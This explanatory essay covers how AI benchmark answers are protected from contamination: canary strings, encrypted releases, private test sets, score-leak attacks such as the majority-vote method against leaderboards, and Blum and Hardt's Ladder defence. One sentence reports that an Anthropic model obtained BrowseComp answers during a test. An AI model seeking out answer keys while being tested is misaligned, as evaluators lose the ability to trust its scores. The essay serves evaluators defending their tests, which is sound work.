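Evaluators hide the answers to a test because a score means little if the model has trained on them. They can ask developers to leave test files out of training, they can publish the files in encrypted form, or they can keep the questions private. The first two methods depend on cooperation. A private test can withstand a deliberate search for the answers, but each score the evaluator reports reveals a little about them. Once models can solve the questions, the answers need little protection.

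### Marker strings

Developers collect much of their training data from the web automatically, so they can pick up a published test by accident. Since 2022, the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, have carried a unique string of characters, called a canary string, with a request that developers filter out any document containing it. Other benchmarks adopted the idea, and many included the BIG-bench string in their own files so that existing filters would catch them too.

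A canary string protects a benchmark only if developers filter their training data for it. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that several leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce canary strings. This doesn't prove that they trained on test questions, because the strings also appear in discussions of the benchmarks. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter for the strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of its method replied that Google looks for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies without the string.

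### Encryption with a published key

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way for a test's creators to keep it out of training data without relying on developers' filters. The creators encrypt the test, for example in a password-protected archive, and publish the password beside it. A program that copies the file gets only unreadable data, while a researcher can open it in seconds. Compression without a password isn't enough, because some collection programs unpack files automatically. Jacovi and colleagues assumed that everyone involved wants clean test data, and left protection against cheating to other researchers.

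OpenAI encrypted the questions and answers of BrowseComp, a test of how well AI agents research questions on the web, and published them with the password in the same file. The test has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025).

Someone without the password might have to try 2^128 keys, but a reader who has it needs to try only one, so the security level against that reader is zero bits however long the key is. The first section's single machine can do 2^55 operations a year, which makes the margin minus 55 bits. The encryption stops accidental copying but not a reader who looks for the key. In 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had obtained answers to BrowseComp questions during a test.

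### Private test sets

An evaluator can instead keep the test on its own machines, encrypted with a key that only it has and that no attacker could find by brute force. But the evaluator has to decrypt the questions to use them, just as a developer has to decrypt model weights. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question. It doesn't receive the answers, but it could pay experts to work them out. Jacovi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat any question sent to a developer's servers as compromised unless the developer guarantees not to train on it.

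For this reason, the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition based on visual puzzles, keep two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. They use one for scores during the competition and have exposed it to commercial AI services. They keep the other fully private for final scoring, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems held by Epoch AI, is private, except that OpenAI, which funded it, has exclusive access to part of it. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. OpenAI had all the problems in the easier tiers but only some of the solutions. In those tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of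 the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't suggest that access raised the scores, but samples this small could miss a moderate effect.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, since outsiders can't check questions they can't see. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

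### How scores reveal the answers

Suppose a private test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator reports the exact score of every submission. A contestant who changes one answer and resubmits can tell from the change in score which answer is right. After 4,001 submissions, the contestant has the whole answer key. Although the key is 4,000 bits long, finding it takes only about 2^12 submissions, and doubling the number of questions raises that only to about 2^13.

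Rounding scores can hide the effect of changing one answer, but it doesn't stop an attack described in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). The contestant submits many sets of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%. For each question, they then choose the most common answer among those sets.

With 1,000 random submissions, about 500 score above 50%, and those average about 50.6%. Their errors mostly cancel out in a majority vote, which gets about 61% of the answers right. The contestant knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions, so the reported score is 11 percentage points too high.

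In general, after k scored submissions on n questions, plain score reporting can be off by about

√(k / n)

multiplied by a constant. For this attack, the constant is about 0.2 while k is small compared with n. The table shows the calculated scores for 4,000 questions.

| Random submissions (k) | √(k / n) | Score of the majority vote | Typical best score of a single submission |
|---|---|---|---|
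| 100 | 0.16 | 54% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 61% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 1.58 | 81% | 53% |

Developers can cause a milder form of this error without meaning to cheat. If they test many versions of a model and keep every change that raises the score, some of those changes will help only on that test's questions.

ARC's organisers used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and gave participants about 10,000 scores, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). That many scores would be far more than enough to recover every answer if the tasks were yes-or-no questions. ARC answers are much harder to guess because each is a grid of coloured squares, and the scores were spread across many teams. The organisers considered overfitting a significant risk but didn't measure how much had occurred.

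### Reporting only real improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives contestants a new score only when a submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Contestants therefore usually learn from a random submission only that it was not a clear improvement, and each improvement makes the next one less likely.

They tried the majority-vote attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which were used for the public scores. A check on the other 8,000 showed that plain reporting had greatly overstated the contestant's ability. The Ladder's score was no further off than the best of the same number of random guesses would be (see the last column of the table).

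They also proved that the Ladder's error is at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 questions, increasing submissions from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the possible error of plain reporting ten times as large, at least until the contestant has the whole answer key. The same increase raises the Ladder's error limit by only about 9%.

The Ladder's main drawback is that it needs many questions. Its guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. The guarantee also weakens if one person opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone has ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as many questions. Honest contestants also lose feedback on submissions that don't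 improve enough on their previous best.

The square-root formula describes what a determined attacker could do, and ordinary contestants may cause much less damage. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real machine-learning contest on Kaggle from 1,785 submissions. The rankings barely changed, because there had been little overfitting. They suggest that people who check a score only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

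The Ladder's guarantee is too loose to be useful for a small test written by experts. With 41 questions, a single score has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. The evaluator has to limit the number of submissions instead, or save a second hidden set for the final scores, as ARC's organisers do.

### When models can solve the questions

The answers to FrontierMath's Tier 4 lost most of their value in about 14 months. When Epoch AI released these problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. By 12 September Astra had also solved the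 last problem unsolved by any AI model, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

OpenAI's access to some of the answers can't explain most of this result. Epoch AI had withheld 20 problems from OpenAI, and it removed seven Tier 4 problems in the June update. Even if all seven were among those 20, 13 withheld problems remained. Astra missed only one problem overall, so it solved at least 12 that OpenAI had not been given, assuming OpenAI's access didn't change with the update.

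Anyone who stole the encrypted answers in July 2025 would have had 14 months to break the encryption before the answers lost most of their value, but searching for an AES-128 key would be impractical for decades. The answers still need some protection, because a developer could use them to make a weaker model look as good as Astra. Answers to tests of safe behaviour need protection however well models score, because a perfect score may only mean that the model has learned the answers.

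Saturation is common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and compared the best model's score on each with the fifth-best. Their saturation index is

exp(−(gap between the two scores / standard error of the gap)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small enough to be due to chance. The standard error calculation uses the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, to avoid giving very large tests too much weight. For a test with 1,000 questions and scores of 90% and 88%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points and the index is 0.94.

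By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence. The index can also be high because the top models are all stuck at the same low score or were all trained on leaked answers, rather than because they have mastered the task.

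Evaluators don't have to protect an answer key if they use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Once somebody publishes a proof, later models can learn it, so that problem no longer works as a test.

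### What each remedy protects against

| Remedy | Protects against | Doesn't protect against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Accidental training, if the developer filters for it | Copies without the string | Very little |
| Encryption with a published key | Automatic copying | Anyone who looks for the key | Slight inconvenience |
| Private test with a properly kept key | People searching for the questions or answers | Leaks through scores, or a developer that keeps the questions it receives | One organisation has to run every test |
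| Fresh questions | Training on the same questions before the test | Questions that follow a familiar pattern, or reuse after the first test | New questions for each round |
| Limited submissions or the Ladder | Leaks through scores | Theft of the questions or answers | Less feedback, and more questions for the Ladder |

Evaluators often need several of these remedies together. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) identifies five ways a model can get information that inflates its score. A private test prevents only one of them, training on the questions themselves. A private test in medical genetics may draw on published case reports that the model was trained on. A model asked to predict an event may have been trained after it happened. A model may also have learned the usual pattern of a question, or find the answer during the test.

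Fresh questions help with the first problem, but only until the evaluator uses them. The people who write them also tend to reuse old patterns. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which models that did well on newly written word problems often failed when the researchers changed the names or numbers. They recommend testing for this by making such changes and comparing the scores.

No precaution taken when a test is released can guarantee that a model won't find the answers while taking it. Whether it finds them depends on what it can access during each run, so the evaluator has to control that access and review what the model did. Few published evaluations give enough detail to judge these protections. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 documents, including developers' reports on their own models, and none covered all five problems.
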